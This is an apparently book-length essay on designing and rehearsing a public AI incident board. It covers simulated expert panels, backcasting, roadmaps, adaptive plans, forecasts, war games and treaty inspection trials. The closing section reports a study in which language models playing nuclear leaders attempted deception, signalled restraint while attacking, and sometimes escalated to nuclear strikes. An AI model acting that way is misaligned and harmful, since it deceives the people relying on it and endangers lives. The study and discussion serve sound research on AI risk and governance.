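The model first simulated five specialists in fields such as policy, technology and public behaviour. They settled on 15 factors with three possible states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations. The simulated panel then scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor would hinder or help each state of another, and stated its confidence. A combination counts as consistent if every factor is in the state that the others support most. A computer then used these scores in 10,000 runs with random disturbances to trace how Germany might develop.

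Next, the model played ten stakeholders, including industry, households and trade unions, who compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one. Finally, it played three modelling experts who turned that pathway into figures for energy models.

Ross and Ross showed that the whole process can run without human intervention and leave a record of more than 250,000 words. They estimate that it takes days instead of months. But they report no comparison with a human panel or with later events, so their demonstration does not show that the simulated experts' judgements were good.

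The instructions also shaped the agreement. The researchers told the model to make its experts argue and to reach one consensus on each item. They asked the stakeholder panel to prefer pathways that reached net-zero emissions by 2050 unless it could justify an exception, and the panel chose a net-zero pathway. The transcript shows every step of the discussion, but not what the panel would have chosen without that instruction.

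Agreement among experts is informative when they could have made different mistakes. If *n* people's errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is as accurate as averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. One model playing five roles draws on the same training each time, so its errors are probably highly correlated. If *r* were 0.9, its five estimates would be equivalent to 5 ÷ 4.6, or about 1.1, independent ones. Adding more roles would barely help, since a hundred would also be equivalent to about 1.1.

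Members of human panels also share errors, though to a lesser degree. If the correlation between respondents' errors were 0.1, CFR's 362 responses would be about as informative as ten independent ones. Respondents who read the same journals and belong to the same organisation could easily share errors to that extent. In a Delphi survey, the feedback can make errors more alike, which is one reason to keep the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

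Ross and Ross suggest that different AI models could play the different experts. That should help somewhat, although models trained on much of the same text may share blind spots. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024), a survey of such tools, reports that groups of language models have sometimes matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Researchers could score those forecasts because the predicted events later either happened or didn't. Pérez-Ortiz nevertheless argues that AI should support policymakers' judgement, not replace it.

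For the incident board, a simulated panel could provide a first draft. Within a few minutes it might produce the point about hospital scans, which the planners could then put to people who work in hospitals. Before relying on the panel's numbers, they could have it estimate the caseload of an existing accident investigator and compare the estimate with the records. They would need to use figures published after the model's training ended, since otherwise it might have memorised them.

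## How does a picture of a working institution become a dated roadmap?

The incident board's planners have a draft charter, a list of weaknesses from the stress test and a wide range of guesses about the caseload. They don't yet know when the board could open or what has to happen first. If they planned forwards from the present, they would probably begin with whatever the ministry usually does, such as appointing a committee. With backcasting, they begin by picturing the institution already at work, then work back to the present.

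### Working backwards from 2030

John Robinson proposed backcasting for energy policy in 1982 and turned it into a general procedure in 1990. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) lists the steps. Planners decide the purpose of the exercise, specify goals and limits, describe the present system, note the outside factors they can't control, work out scenarios that reach the goals, and examine the consequences. In a version Quist developed, they also ask what has to change, how it could change and who would have to act.

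The board's planners might describe a single case. In March 2030, the board publishes a report on a hospital whose AI system for reading scans missed 40 tumours. The hospital had reported the problem in June 2029. Investigators obtained the logs, interviewed the developer's engineers and found that a software update had changed how the system handled images from one make of scanner. Other hospitals now run a test after every update. The planners would then ask what must have been in place for each part of this story to happen.

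| Need | What has to be true by 2030 | How it could come about | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The developer has kept the logs and must hand them over | A statute | Parliament |
| Money | The board can pay for outside tests of the system | A budget that lasts more than one year | Finance ministry |
| Staff | Some investigators understand medical software | Pay above the usual government scale | The board's chair |
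| Methods | Investigators can work out why a system failed | Trials on old incidents | Investigators and outside researchers |
| Consent | The hospital reports the problem, and engineers speak openly | A duty to report, and legal protection for witnesses | Parliament, hospitals and developers |

The last row shows a gap in the draft charter. The chair may open a case, but the charter doesn't require anyone to tell the chair when something has gone wrong. Testers reading the charter clause by clause could easily miss this because no clause covers it.

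Kishita and colleagues reserve backcasting for goals that present trends will not reach. If a government only wanted an existing regulator to investigate a few more AI accidents, ordinary planning would be enough. The board is a better candidate for backcasting because companies now investigate their own accidents and keep the findings private, and continuing that practice would never produce a public report.

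*Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) points out that backcasting puts what people want ahead of what seems feasible. This stops planners from giving up on a design too soon, but it can also leave them with an attractive picture and no realistic way of reaching it. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) returned to three Dutch exercises, including one on alternatives to meat, seven to ten years after they ended. It found that such exercises can lead to substantial activity in research, business and government, but not automatically. Where activity followed, networks of people had found the money and other resources for it. The board's planners therefore need to add names, costs and dates to their table.

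### What roadmapping adds

According to *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation* (Phaal, 2020), Motorola developed technology roadmapping in the 1970s to match its research to the products it planned to sell. Its first published roadmap covered car radios and extended ten years ahead.

The most flexible form of roadmap is a chart with time running from left to right and several layers from top to bottom. The top layer shows why anyone needs to act, such as a change in the market. The middle layer shows what the organisation will offer, and the bottom layer shows how, including the technology and money it will need. Planners can start with a product and trace which research must finish first, or start with a research project and check whether any product needs it. Phaal describes a packaging company whose central laboratory had a history of developing technologies that its business units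 never used. After several roadmapping workshops, the company moved research money towards the units' priorities.

The top layer of the incident board's chart would show elections, parliamentary sessions and expected changes in AI. The middle layer would show when the board can receive reports, demand records and publish findings. The bottom layer would show the five needs from the backcasting table.

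Motorola's chief executive could order two departments to follow the same plan, but a minister cannot order parliament to pass a law or a court to uphold it. The chart for a public institution therefore needs a separate entry for each approval, with a date and a person responsible for seeking it. In *Innovation policy roadmapping as a systemic instrument for policy design*, Ahlqvist, Valovirta and colleagues adapt the method to government by covering many organisations and the policy instruments already in use. For the board, this would mean checking which records accident investigators and data protection officials can already demand.

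Phaal also reports lessons from a Dutch government study of 78 roadmapping initiatives, each covering a whole industry or sector. Such initiatives need a clear link to decision-makers and clear finances, and they are much easier to launch within an existing network, such as an industry association. Another lesson is that industry should own industry roadmaps from the outset. This would be bad advice for the incident board, because the companies it will investigate would then control the plan for setting it up. The planners could consult the association and leave ownership with the ministry.

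Motorola required a "minority report" alongside each roadmap so that people who disagreed with the consensus could explain why. This practice would transfer well. An official who thinks an existing regulator could do the board's work for half the money should write the first minority report.

### The board's timetable

The simplest plan for the board runs in sequence. Parliament takes 12 months to pass the legal mandate, the chair takes 9 months to hire the staff, and the staff take 6 months to develop and test their methods. The board opens after 27 months. This assumes that nobody can hire staff for a body that does not legally exist, and that only permanent staff can develop the methods.

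The planners can drop the second assumption. An interim team on loan from existing accident investigators and universities could develop the methods while ministers negotiate the mandate. The board would then open after 12 + 9 = 21 months. The costs below are invented and use the drafters' figure of $150,000 a year per employee.

| Step | When | Owner | Cost | Stop and rethink if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
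| Legal mandate | Months 1–12 | The sponsoring minister | $600,000 (four officials for a year) | Parliament removes the power to demand records |
| Methods | Months 1–6 | Head of the interim team | $300,000 (four people for six months) | The team cannot explain three of five old incidents, even with full records |
| Hiring | Months 13–21 | The board's chair | $1.1 million (20 people who join at an even rate) | Fewer than eight investigators have accepted by month 18 |

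These steps have dates and sums of money that an outsider can check, unlike the next steps the San Francisco hackathon teams published. The stopping conditions matter because people who have spent a year on a plan are reluctant to abandon it. A board that opened without access to records might even do harm, since the public would believe somebody was investigating.

The shorter plan is also cheaper if the bill passes. In the 27-month plan, 20 permanent staff draw salaries for six months before they take a case, which costs $1.5 million. The interim team costs $300,000, but the ministry has to pay for it even if the bill fails. If the ministry cares only about average cost, the interim team is worth having whenever the bill has more than a 20% chance of passing (0.2 × $1.5 million = $300,000).

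Developing the methods faster would not bring the opening forward, because the law and the hiring take all 21 months. The interim team could start as late as the end of month 15 and still finish on time, but starting earlier lets its trials affect the bill. For example, if the team finds that investigators need logs from the 90 days before an accident, the drafters can add that requirement while the statute is still a draft.

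The 21-month plan assumes that an existing body will agree to host the team and that companies will lend it records from old incidents. Parliament may also change the bill so much that the team has to redo half its methods. Redoing them would take three more months and another $150,000, but the team could do this while the chair was hiring.

All these durations are guesses, and a minister who announces a date should allow for that. For high-risk programmes, GAO's *Cost Contingency* suggests choosing a budget that has a 70% or 80% chance of being enough, though it warns that doing this for every project can make the whole set unaffordable. Planners can treat dates the same way. Suppose the bill has an even chance of passing within 12 months and an 80% chance of passing within 20. Even if hiring then takes exactly nine months, the minister has only an even chance of meeting a month 21 date,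 but an 80% chance of meeting a month 29 date.

### Six steps at 80%

The roadmap has three rows, but its success depends on six events. The government has to introduce the bill, parliament has to pass it with the power over records intact, and the finance ministry has to fund the board. The chair has to hire enough investigators, their methods have to work on a real case, and the first developer to refuse a demand for records has to lose in court. Suppose each event has a 0.8 chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the plan would fail about three times in four even though each step is likely.

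Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of calculation famous in *Implementation* (1973), their book about a federal programme in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland*, an essay on the book, explains that they blamed much of the difficulty on "the complexity of joint action", meaning that many participants had to give approvals and then keep to their agreements.

The result depends heavily on the guessed probability. At 0.9 per step the board's chance would be 53%, and at 0.7 it would be 12%. The calculation also assumes only one attempt at each step. Bowen (1982) made this point in a reply that used other rules of probability to argue that success is much more likely than simple multiplication suggests. The people carrying out a plan can try again after a refusal, seek several approvals as a package, build momentum so that one agreement makes the next more likely, or scale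 back the policy.

If the planners could repeat each failed step once, with the same 0.8 chance, each step would have a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 chance of success, and all six would succeed 78% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because a parliament that has just rejected a bill is likely to reject it again. If second attempts had only a 0.4 chance, all six steps would succeed 46% of the time. Second attempts also take time, and another year in parliament would move the opening from month 21 to month 33. Packaging steps together takes less time. If one vote settled both the statute and the budget, and still had a 0.8 chance, five steps would remain and the board's chance would rise from 26% to 33%.

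### Plans that change when the facts do

A roadmap with fixed dates still commits the board to 15 investigators, although the expert panel's second-round estimates ran from 10 to 120 cases a year. Planners who expect to learn more can write an adaptive plan instead. They commit to a few early steps and decide at the start what to watch and how they will respond. A signpost is an observable event, agreed in advance, that triggers a review or change of the plan. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) separates this idea into the information that planners track and the value at which they act.

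Haasnoot and colleagues tried their method on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. For each measure, they estimated a "sell-by date", after which it would no longer meet the targets for flood safety and water supply. They estimated that existing policy would last about 30 years, and that improvements to it would add about 10 more. They then drew a diagram like a metro map, showing which measures the government could switch to at each point. Some choices rule out others. For example, if the government builds bigger pumps and holds the lake at its present level, it can no longer store more water by raising that level.

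An obvious measure for the incident board is the number of serious incidents, which the interim team could start counting before the board opens. Suppose the signpost is ten incidents within six months. If incidents happen independently and the true rate is 12 a year, as the drafters assumed, the chance of a false alarm in any given six months is about 8%. If the true rate is 30 a year, the panel's median, the chance of reaching the signpost is about 93%. A signpost of five incidents in three months would give a quicker but less reliable answer, with an 18% chance of a false alarm and an 87% chance of detecting the higher rate.

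The planners also have to choose a response, and Haasnoot and colleagues describe four kinds. A corrective action adjusts the plan, for example by hiring more investigators. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, for example by publishing rules on which cases the board will take first. A capitalising action uses an opportunity, such as the chance to look for common causes across a larger number of cases. A reassessment, the most drastic response, reopens the whole design because its main assumptions have failed. At 100 incidents a year, the planners should probably ask whether a board that investigates accidents one at a time is the right institution.

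A good response can still come too late. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, by Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, examines this problem for climate policy. If a board receives 30 cases a year and can complete 12, its backlog grows by 18 a year. If it spent six months counting cases and nine months hiring, about 22 cases would be waiting, almost two years' work for the original staff. The chair could shorten the delay by keeping a list of approved candidates or by agreeing in advance to borrow investigators from other bodies.

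There is little evidence that adaptive plans work better than fixed ones. Haasnoot and colleagues call their Dutch case a tentative first test with many simplifying assumptions. They also quote an earlier warning that nobody can prove a planning method works by following a single plan over time without a competing plan to compare it with. The main argument for an adaptive board is therefore the obvious weakness of fixing its size before anyone has counted the incidents.

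### Who decides that a signpost has been reached?

In *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. The board's chair would be a poor judge of the caseload signpost, because a higher count would justify a bigger budget. The finance ministry would have the opposite interest. A public auditor who reports to parliament could count the incidents from a published list, though somebody would still have to decide whether a missed tumour counts as a serious injury.

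Other signposts depend on facts that only a company holds. Suppose the planners agreed to review the board's powers once AI had made a leading developer's research at least 1.5 times as fast. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of this kind of speed-up at the AI company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks on the study, examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

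On those central figures, AI alone would have made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, and we would already have passed the signpost. But METR also recalculated the speed-up under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and got values from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the AI-driven figure would be only 1.08. One of METR's main conclusions is that growth in computing power does not explain the change, but it removed the specific evidence for this from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it.

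The planners could reduce this problem by giving a named evaluator a legal right to the data and deciding beforehand what happens when the evidence is unclear. If reaching a signpost only triggers a review, they could proceed as if it had been reached when the measurement is uncertain or late. Parliament could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before giving the board new powers.

### A 21-month plan and a forecast for 2027

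METR's study also had a large effect on a forecast that makes the board's timetable look slow. The forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present the group's forecast of 10 November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers choose to slow down substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

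If the planners started on 1 January 2027, the statute would pass at the end of that year. The board would open in October 2028 on the 21-month plan, or in April 2029 on the 27-month plan, and its first report could take another 12 months. Even the slowest of the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues describe puts the arrival of the superhuman researcher in mid-2028, before the board would open. The American bills might not be faster, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

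The forecast itself changes quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The sharp change came less than three months later. The model behind Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the team now infers from METR's figures.

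A planner should not rebuild a 21-month schedule every time such a forecast moves. But the direction of the latest change matters, and planners can use the forecast to find which parts of the design depend on AI staying much as it is. The draft charter defines a serious incident as one that causes death, injury or a loss above $10 million. If AI systems were doing most of a developer's research, one might switch off its monitoring software without causing any of these harms, and the board could not open a case. Adding such near misses to the definition now would take almost no work.

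More capable AI could also help investigators read logs and develop methods, but the institution would not open any sooner, because parliament and recruitment cause the delay.

### Build early or wait?

People who want to build early can point to the length of the chain. If the government starts only after a major accident, it will have no board for at least another 21 months, and companies may have deleted the records long before then. An early start makes sense even if the 2027 forecast is wrong, because the board may then be ready when powerful AI arrives. If the forecast is right, the board will still be late, but by less than if the government had waited.

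The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows what the board will face. The planners could be wrong about what counts as an incident, how many staff the board needs and what powers it should have, and a statute is hard to change. Haasnoot and colleagues cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people who don't know a technology's side effects should favour decisions they can correct, monitor the effects closely and stay flexible. A government that creates a permanent board in 2028 for the accidents of 2026 may use up its political support on the wrong institution.

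But planners learn little by waiting unless somebody is collecting evidence. The interim team could do this for $50,000 a month, or $900,000 in total if it ran for 18 months instead of six, and the ministry could close it within weeks. If the team started in January 2027 and finished its methods in June, it could take a first case from any willing company in July, 15 months before the board could open. It would have no power to demand records, so it might never learn of the worst incidents, but it would replace some of the panel's guesses with real cases.

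Backcasting can help the planners decide what else to do now. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch government research agency PBL, describes the method as a way to identify near-term decisions that keep long-term goals within reach. For the incident board, the clearest example is a duty to preserve records. Parliament can decide in 2028 whether the board may compel testimony, but by then nobody will be able to recover logs that a bank deleted in 2027. Parliament could therefore pass a short law on records first and decide on the more disputed powers once it has the evidence.

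A government that starts with a cheap, voluntary arrangement can easily stop there. Developers could argue that the arrangement works, and ministers could put off the harder vote on legislation. The planners might guard against this by giving the interim team a fixed closing date, such as the end of month 18, and requiring the minister to bring either a bill or a public explanation to parliament before then.

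## Can an institution be rehearsed before it exists?

The incident board's interim team could take its first real case 15 months before the board opens. Planners can start practising even earlier by having people act out parts of the board's work. Unlike a draft clause, which only has to satisfy its readers, a rehearsal requires somebody to do the job while other people react.

Rehearsals differ in how much of the situation is real. In a tabletop exercise, people play roles and discuss how they would respond as a facilitator reveals a scenario. A role-playing game adds rules and rounds, so one team's move changes what the others face next. In a mock operation, staff do their actual tasks, such as extracting logs from a computer, on an invented or closed case. A limited pilot is a temporary body that handles a few real cases with restricted powers.

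| Form | How the incident board might use it | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Officials discuss the first two days after a hospital's AI system harms patients | Whether everyone knows who decides, and whether that person has the power | Whether the staff could do the work |
| Role-playing game | Teams play the board, two developers and a foreign government over several years | How others might respond to the board, for example by moving records abroad | How often real companies would do so |
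| Mock operation | Investigators receive the logs of an old accident and have a month to explain it | Methods, skills and working time | Whether a company would hand over the logs during a live dispute |
| Limited pilot | The interim team investigates an accident at a willing company | Real costs, and whether the findings survive criticism | How unwilling companies would behave |

The forms lower in the table generally cost more. Planners who go straight to a pilot might spend months preparing before they discover that nobody has the authority to open a case, which a tabletop exercise could have revealed in an afternoon. A pilot may also be less realistic than a game in some ways. Companies that volunteer for a pilot probably have less to hide than those that refuse, so a game in which former company lawyers try to obstruct the board may give a better idea of the resistance it will meet,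 even though the accident is invented.

### Intelligence Rising

A group of academics has been developing Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, since 2019. The *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, describes sessions of about four hours for four to twelve players, who play characters such as elected officials and their AI advisers, or technology chief executives and their teams. Each round covers two years, and teams choose which AI technologies to pursue and which policies or deals to attempt. A facilitator works out the consequences, using dice when an outcome is uncertain.

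Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) reported in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* that they had tried an earlier version of their role-play format at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played over four years through structured questioning of three senior facilitators. The facilitators recalled that races between teams made the simulated world less stable, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

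The three facilitators had seen far more games than any player, so they were well placed to notice patterns. But they had also helped design the game and write the paper, and their memories may favour the sessions that best illustrated what they had built the game to teach. Because they share much of the same experience, their errors may also be correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, their three opinions would be equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones under the formula used earlier for expert panels.

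The rules affect the results too. The designers decide how quickly research advances and how much a lead is worth, and both choices influence how hard the players race. Players might therefore race because of the rules, so a game cannot show that alarm about runaway competition is justified, although Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says the project "validates growing alarm" about it.

Planners can use the study to identify problems to examine. For example, if an agreement in the game collapses because nobody can check whether the others are keeping it, the designers of a real agreement should ask who would do the checking. Planners cannot use the study to estimate how often real agreements would collapse.

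To learn whether a proposed institution helps, researchers could run some games with it and others without it. For example, they might include an international incident board in 20 games, leave it out of another 20, and count how many agreements survive in each set. At the usual game size and length, this would take 160 hours of play and 160 to 480 players. The result would still be a finding about the game, but facilitators would not have to judge the institution's effect from memory.

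A two-year round also hides most of an institution's daily work. The incident board would complete an investigation within half a round, so a player might just announce that the board had published its findings. The other teams could decide whether to believe the findings, but they would learn nothing about how investigators had obtained the logs.

### Later games

*Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, explains why Google DeepMind designed a game about AI's effects on science with Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity behind Intelligence Rising. The designers considered science suitable because policymakers, funders, university researchers and companies have to work together despite having different incentives and timetables. They also argue that written forecasts do not make people deal with "the messiness of human decision-making". More than 250 people had played Intelligence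 Rising by the time *Science 2030* was written.

In June 2026, staff from DeepMind, the charity and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented Science 2030 at a festival in London. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes it as a way to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI in science. Engineers can check a wind tunnel's measurements against a real aircraft, but neither description of Science 2030 gives a result that anyone could compare with later events, or names a decision that changed because of the game. The organisers could publish the players' main expectations now and check them in 2030.

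The US–China simulation at the 2026 Ashby Workshops dealt more directly with governments. According to Fathom, the players concluded that the best time for diplomacy may be when the United States has a technological advantage, because China then has the most to gain from an agreement. They also found that they could not negotiate abroad without first agreeing on an AI policy at home.

The conclusion about domestic policy is more useful to someone designing an institution than the one about American advantage. Before a government sends negotiators, somebody has to settle disagreements between its departments and decide what the negotiators may offer. Planners can check whether any office has that authority. The conclusion about American advantage depends on how China's leaders would respond. They might see an offer from a stronger rival as an attempt to lock in its lead, and the event's published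 speaker list includes nobody from the Chinese government.

Fathom's *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026) reports that more than 150 people attended the workshops in total. Fathom does not give the simulation's rules or the number of players, so another group could not repeat the simulation to check its conclusions. The event operated under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule helps officials speak freely and would not prevent Fathom from publishing how the simulation worked.

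### From benefits to misuse to implementation

Violet teaming combines red-teaming, which looks for weak points, with blue-teaming, which builds defences, and also considers the people and organisations around the system. Researchers proposed it in 2023. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot workshop that they believe was the first to apply it.

The workshop was about using AI to monitor samples from people and the environment for any dangerous microbe, not just those on a fixed list. The participants included researchers in this kind of monitoring, biologists, AI specialists, security experts, and people who had managed or advised government programmes. The organisers divided them into groups of four or five and tried to put someone from each field in every group. The groups had about an hour in each session.

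In the first session, the groups played a US Department of Defense advisory committee and chose the AI capabilities that would help most. They then played a well-funded group planning a biological attack and considered whether the same capabilities would help them. In the last session, they played government managers who had to put the capabilities to use, deal with the dangers they had just found, and find the money, data and partners they needed.

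In the misuse session, the groups found that the particular capabilities they had chosen would make an attack plan more complicated than the alternatives. They worried more that someone might tamper with the monitoring system to create false alarms, which could distract officials from a real attack or destroy trust in the system. These findings were surprising because public debate at the time often focused on AI helping attackers design more dangerous microbes.

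In response to a faked laboratory result, one group proposed telephoning the laboratory before acting on any result with serious consequences. A group revised another proposal after policy experts pointed out that the agency in the scenario lacked the legal authority to carry it out. In a workshop with only technical experts, this problem might have gone unnoticed until somebody tried to use the proposal.

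Batalis and colleagues think the order of the sessions helped because participants knew from the start that they would have a chance to repair any problem they found, which made them more willing to discuss problems openly. This is plausible, but the organisers did not compare these groups with others that discussed benefits, misuse and implementation separately. They also do not say how many people took part.

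The organisers acknowledge other limits. They wanted a wide range of ideas and did not try to measure the performance or risk of any system. Participants sometimes lacked the background to follow one another's subjects, and the conversation wandered or stayed too general. In the misuse session, the scenario lacked details, so some groups spent time debating what to focus on, although those open discussions also produced the most original ideas. A different topic, scenario or set of experts could produce different results.

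Planners could use the same sequence to test the incident board. After drafting the board's powers, the group could play a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing failure. The developer might report hundreds of trivial faults so that the serious one goes unnoticed. As planners again, the group would then have to write rules for sorting reports and decide whether the board could penalise a company for flooding it.

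### Chemical inspectors practise before the treaty

Diplomats have used much more realistic rehearsals. In the 1980s, they were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty to ban chemical weapons and send international inspectors to verify compliance. One proposed procedure, the "challenge inspection", would let a member state demand that inspectors visit almost any site in another member state at short notice. Governments feared inspectors would learn unrelated military or commercial secrets.

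Planners also had trouble estimating what resources the inspectorate would need. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found these the hardest thing to quantify without trial inspections of existing facilities. Over the next few years, governments held such trials at their own sites. Yugoslavia and West Germany, for example, reported on theirs in 1990 to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva.

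Britain held six practice challenge inspections. Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation, recalls in *Inspections on Request* that the early ones went badly. Inspectors had to argue for access "inch by inch", and sometimes won entry to a building only to find it empty. They became frustrated, then more suspicious, and demanded more access.

The hosts therefore tried letting the inspectors choose which places to enter, up to a limit. The British called this random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could enter any 20% of the visible bunkers in a highly secured area. At a site where people designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors enter up to 20% of them. The hosts covered secret equipment before the inspectors went in.

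Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that Britain proposed random selective access to the other negotiators based on four trials at military sites. The finished treaty's rules for challenge inspections, *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, list "random selective access techniques" among the ways a host may protect secrets. They also apply the principle to the inside of sensitive buildings, as the British had done.

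Cooper overstates the case in writing that the inspectors' free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of the zones. If a host hid weapons in one of 40 zones, inspectors who chose eight would have a 20% chance of entering the right one. If the weapons filled five zones, the chance of entering at least one of them would be about 69%. The method is better at exposing a large stockpile than a small one, though even a 20% chance of exposure might deter a government.

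The incident board could not simply copy it. A random sample can help show that a site contains nothing forbidden, but an investigator who wants to know why a payments agent sent $15 million to the wrong accounts needs that agent's records from the night it happened. But the board's planners could still hold a mock investigation at a developer's office to find out which secrets the company needs to protect and how to examine the rest.

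The British trials also taught lessons about behaviour that a drafter could easily miss. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) includes a list that the British official John Walker presented to a workshop. In it, he warned hosts not to be too helpful, because inspectors then became suspicious and felt they were being led.

Tucker also explains that the trials had tested only teams of about ten people, while a large military or industrial site might require many more. The workshop, in effect a tabletop exercise for 28 experts from eight countries, used a scenario with 30 inspectors. Only two airlines flew to the country each day, and each had ten free seats. A third of the team would have to wait for the next day's flights, a problem that a team of ten would not have had.

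The trials had helped make the challenge inspection procedure workable, but they could not test the more basic assumption that governments would be willing to use it. The treaty came into force in April 1997, and more than five years later no state had asked for a challenge inspection. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but had not requested one. The reasons Tucker mentions are political considerations, the protection of intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request.

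### Seismologists practise on earthquakes

Scientists rehearsed the monitoring of a nuclear test ban on a larger scale. A treaty would need a network that could detect seismic waves from underground explosions and distinguish them from those of earthquakes. The Geneva conference set up a group of scientific experts in 1976 to design one, and the group held three international trials before diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

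In the first test, in 1984, countries exchanged short lists of measurements, such as when a wave had arrived and how strong it was. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings of the waves, which let analysts elsewhere check the readings. Four experimental data centres processed the results. The third test began in 1995 with a single international centre, which received continuous data from some stations and requested recordings from others when needed.

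The treaty adopted much the same arrangement, with one international data centre, 50 primary seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. Over 11 years, the tests took the design from lists of measurements to full recordings and from four centres to one. Cost and diplomacy also influenced the final network, and we cannot tell from the order of events alone how much each test contributed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it have not. Its monitoring network has operated anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. This is an unusual case of an institution's technical part working before its full legal powers are in effect.

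The seismologists also had a great advantage because earthquakes gave them real signals every day. They could check whether stations agreed about an event and whether any events had been missed. The British inspectors practised at sites that their own government believed contained no chemical weapons, so they could learn how to negotiate access but not how often they would detect cheating.

### Is AI oversight easier to rehearse?

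Governments could begin some trials now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries might check one another's AI work. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the specialised chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These inspections need permission more than new technology, and two friendly governments could try them at a few sites.

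Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread one large training run over many smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they examine need years of research before anyone could use them. Many AI inspectors would therefore have to wait for working instruments, which seismologists already had when they began to practise.

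AI inspections are easier to rehearse than chemical weapons inspections in one respect, because organisers can stage a violation safely. They could set an agreed limit on training, have one team secretly exceed it on rented chips, and ask inspectors to find the hidden run. If the inspectors found the hidden run in each of 20 independent trials, the organisers could be 95% confident that inspectors would detect at least 86% of similar runs. That estimate would not cover methods the inspectors had never practised against, which a real violator would look for.

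The incident board could rehearse in much the same way. Engineers could plant a fault in a small AI system and let it cause a simulated accident. Three teams of investigators could then each examine an identical copy of the system and its logs, which air accident investigators cannot do with wreckage. If all three teams found the planted fault, the planners would have some evidence that their methods worked. If each team found a different cause, the methods would need more work before anyone relied on a public finding.

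Real cases would be less tidy. A developer might refuse to let anyone copy its model, or might have replaced the model before the investigation began. Some systems also give different answers to the same request. A board would need to practice its methods regularly on new kinds of AI, since one that passed its trials in 2027 might face quite different systems when it opened in late 2028.

### What do AI players add?

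AI models can fill the roles in a game, as they can on an expert panel. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint and attack. Both players moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only the side responsible that it was accidental.

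The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns. They attempted deception, and threats more often led to counter-escalation than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence.

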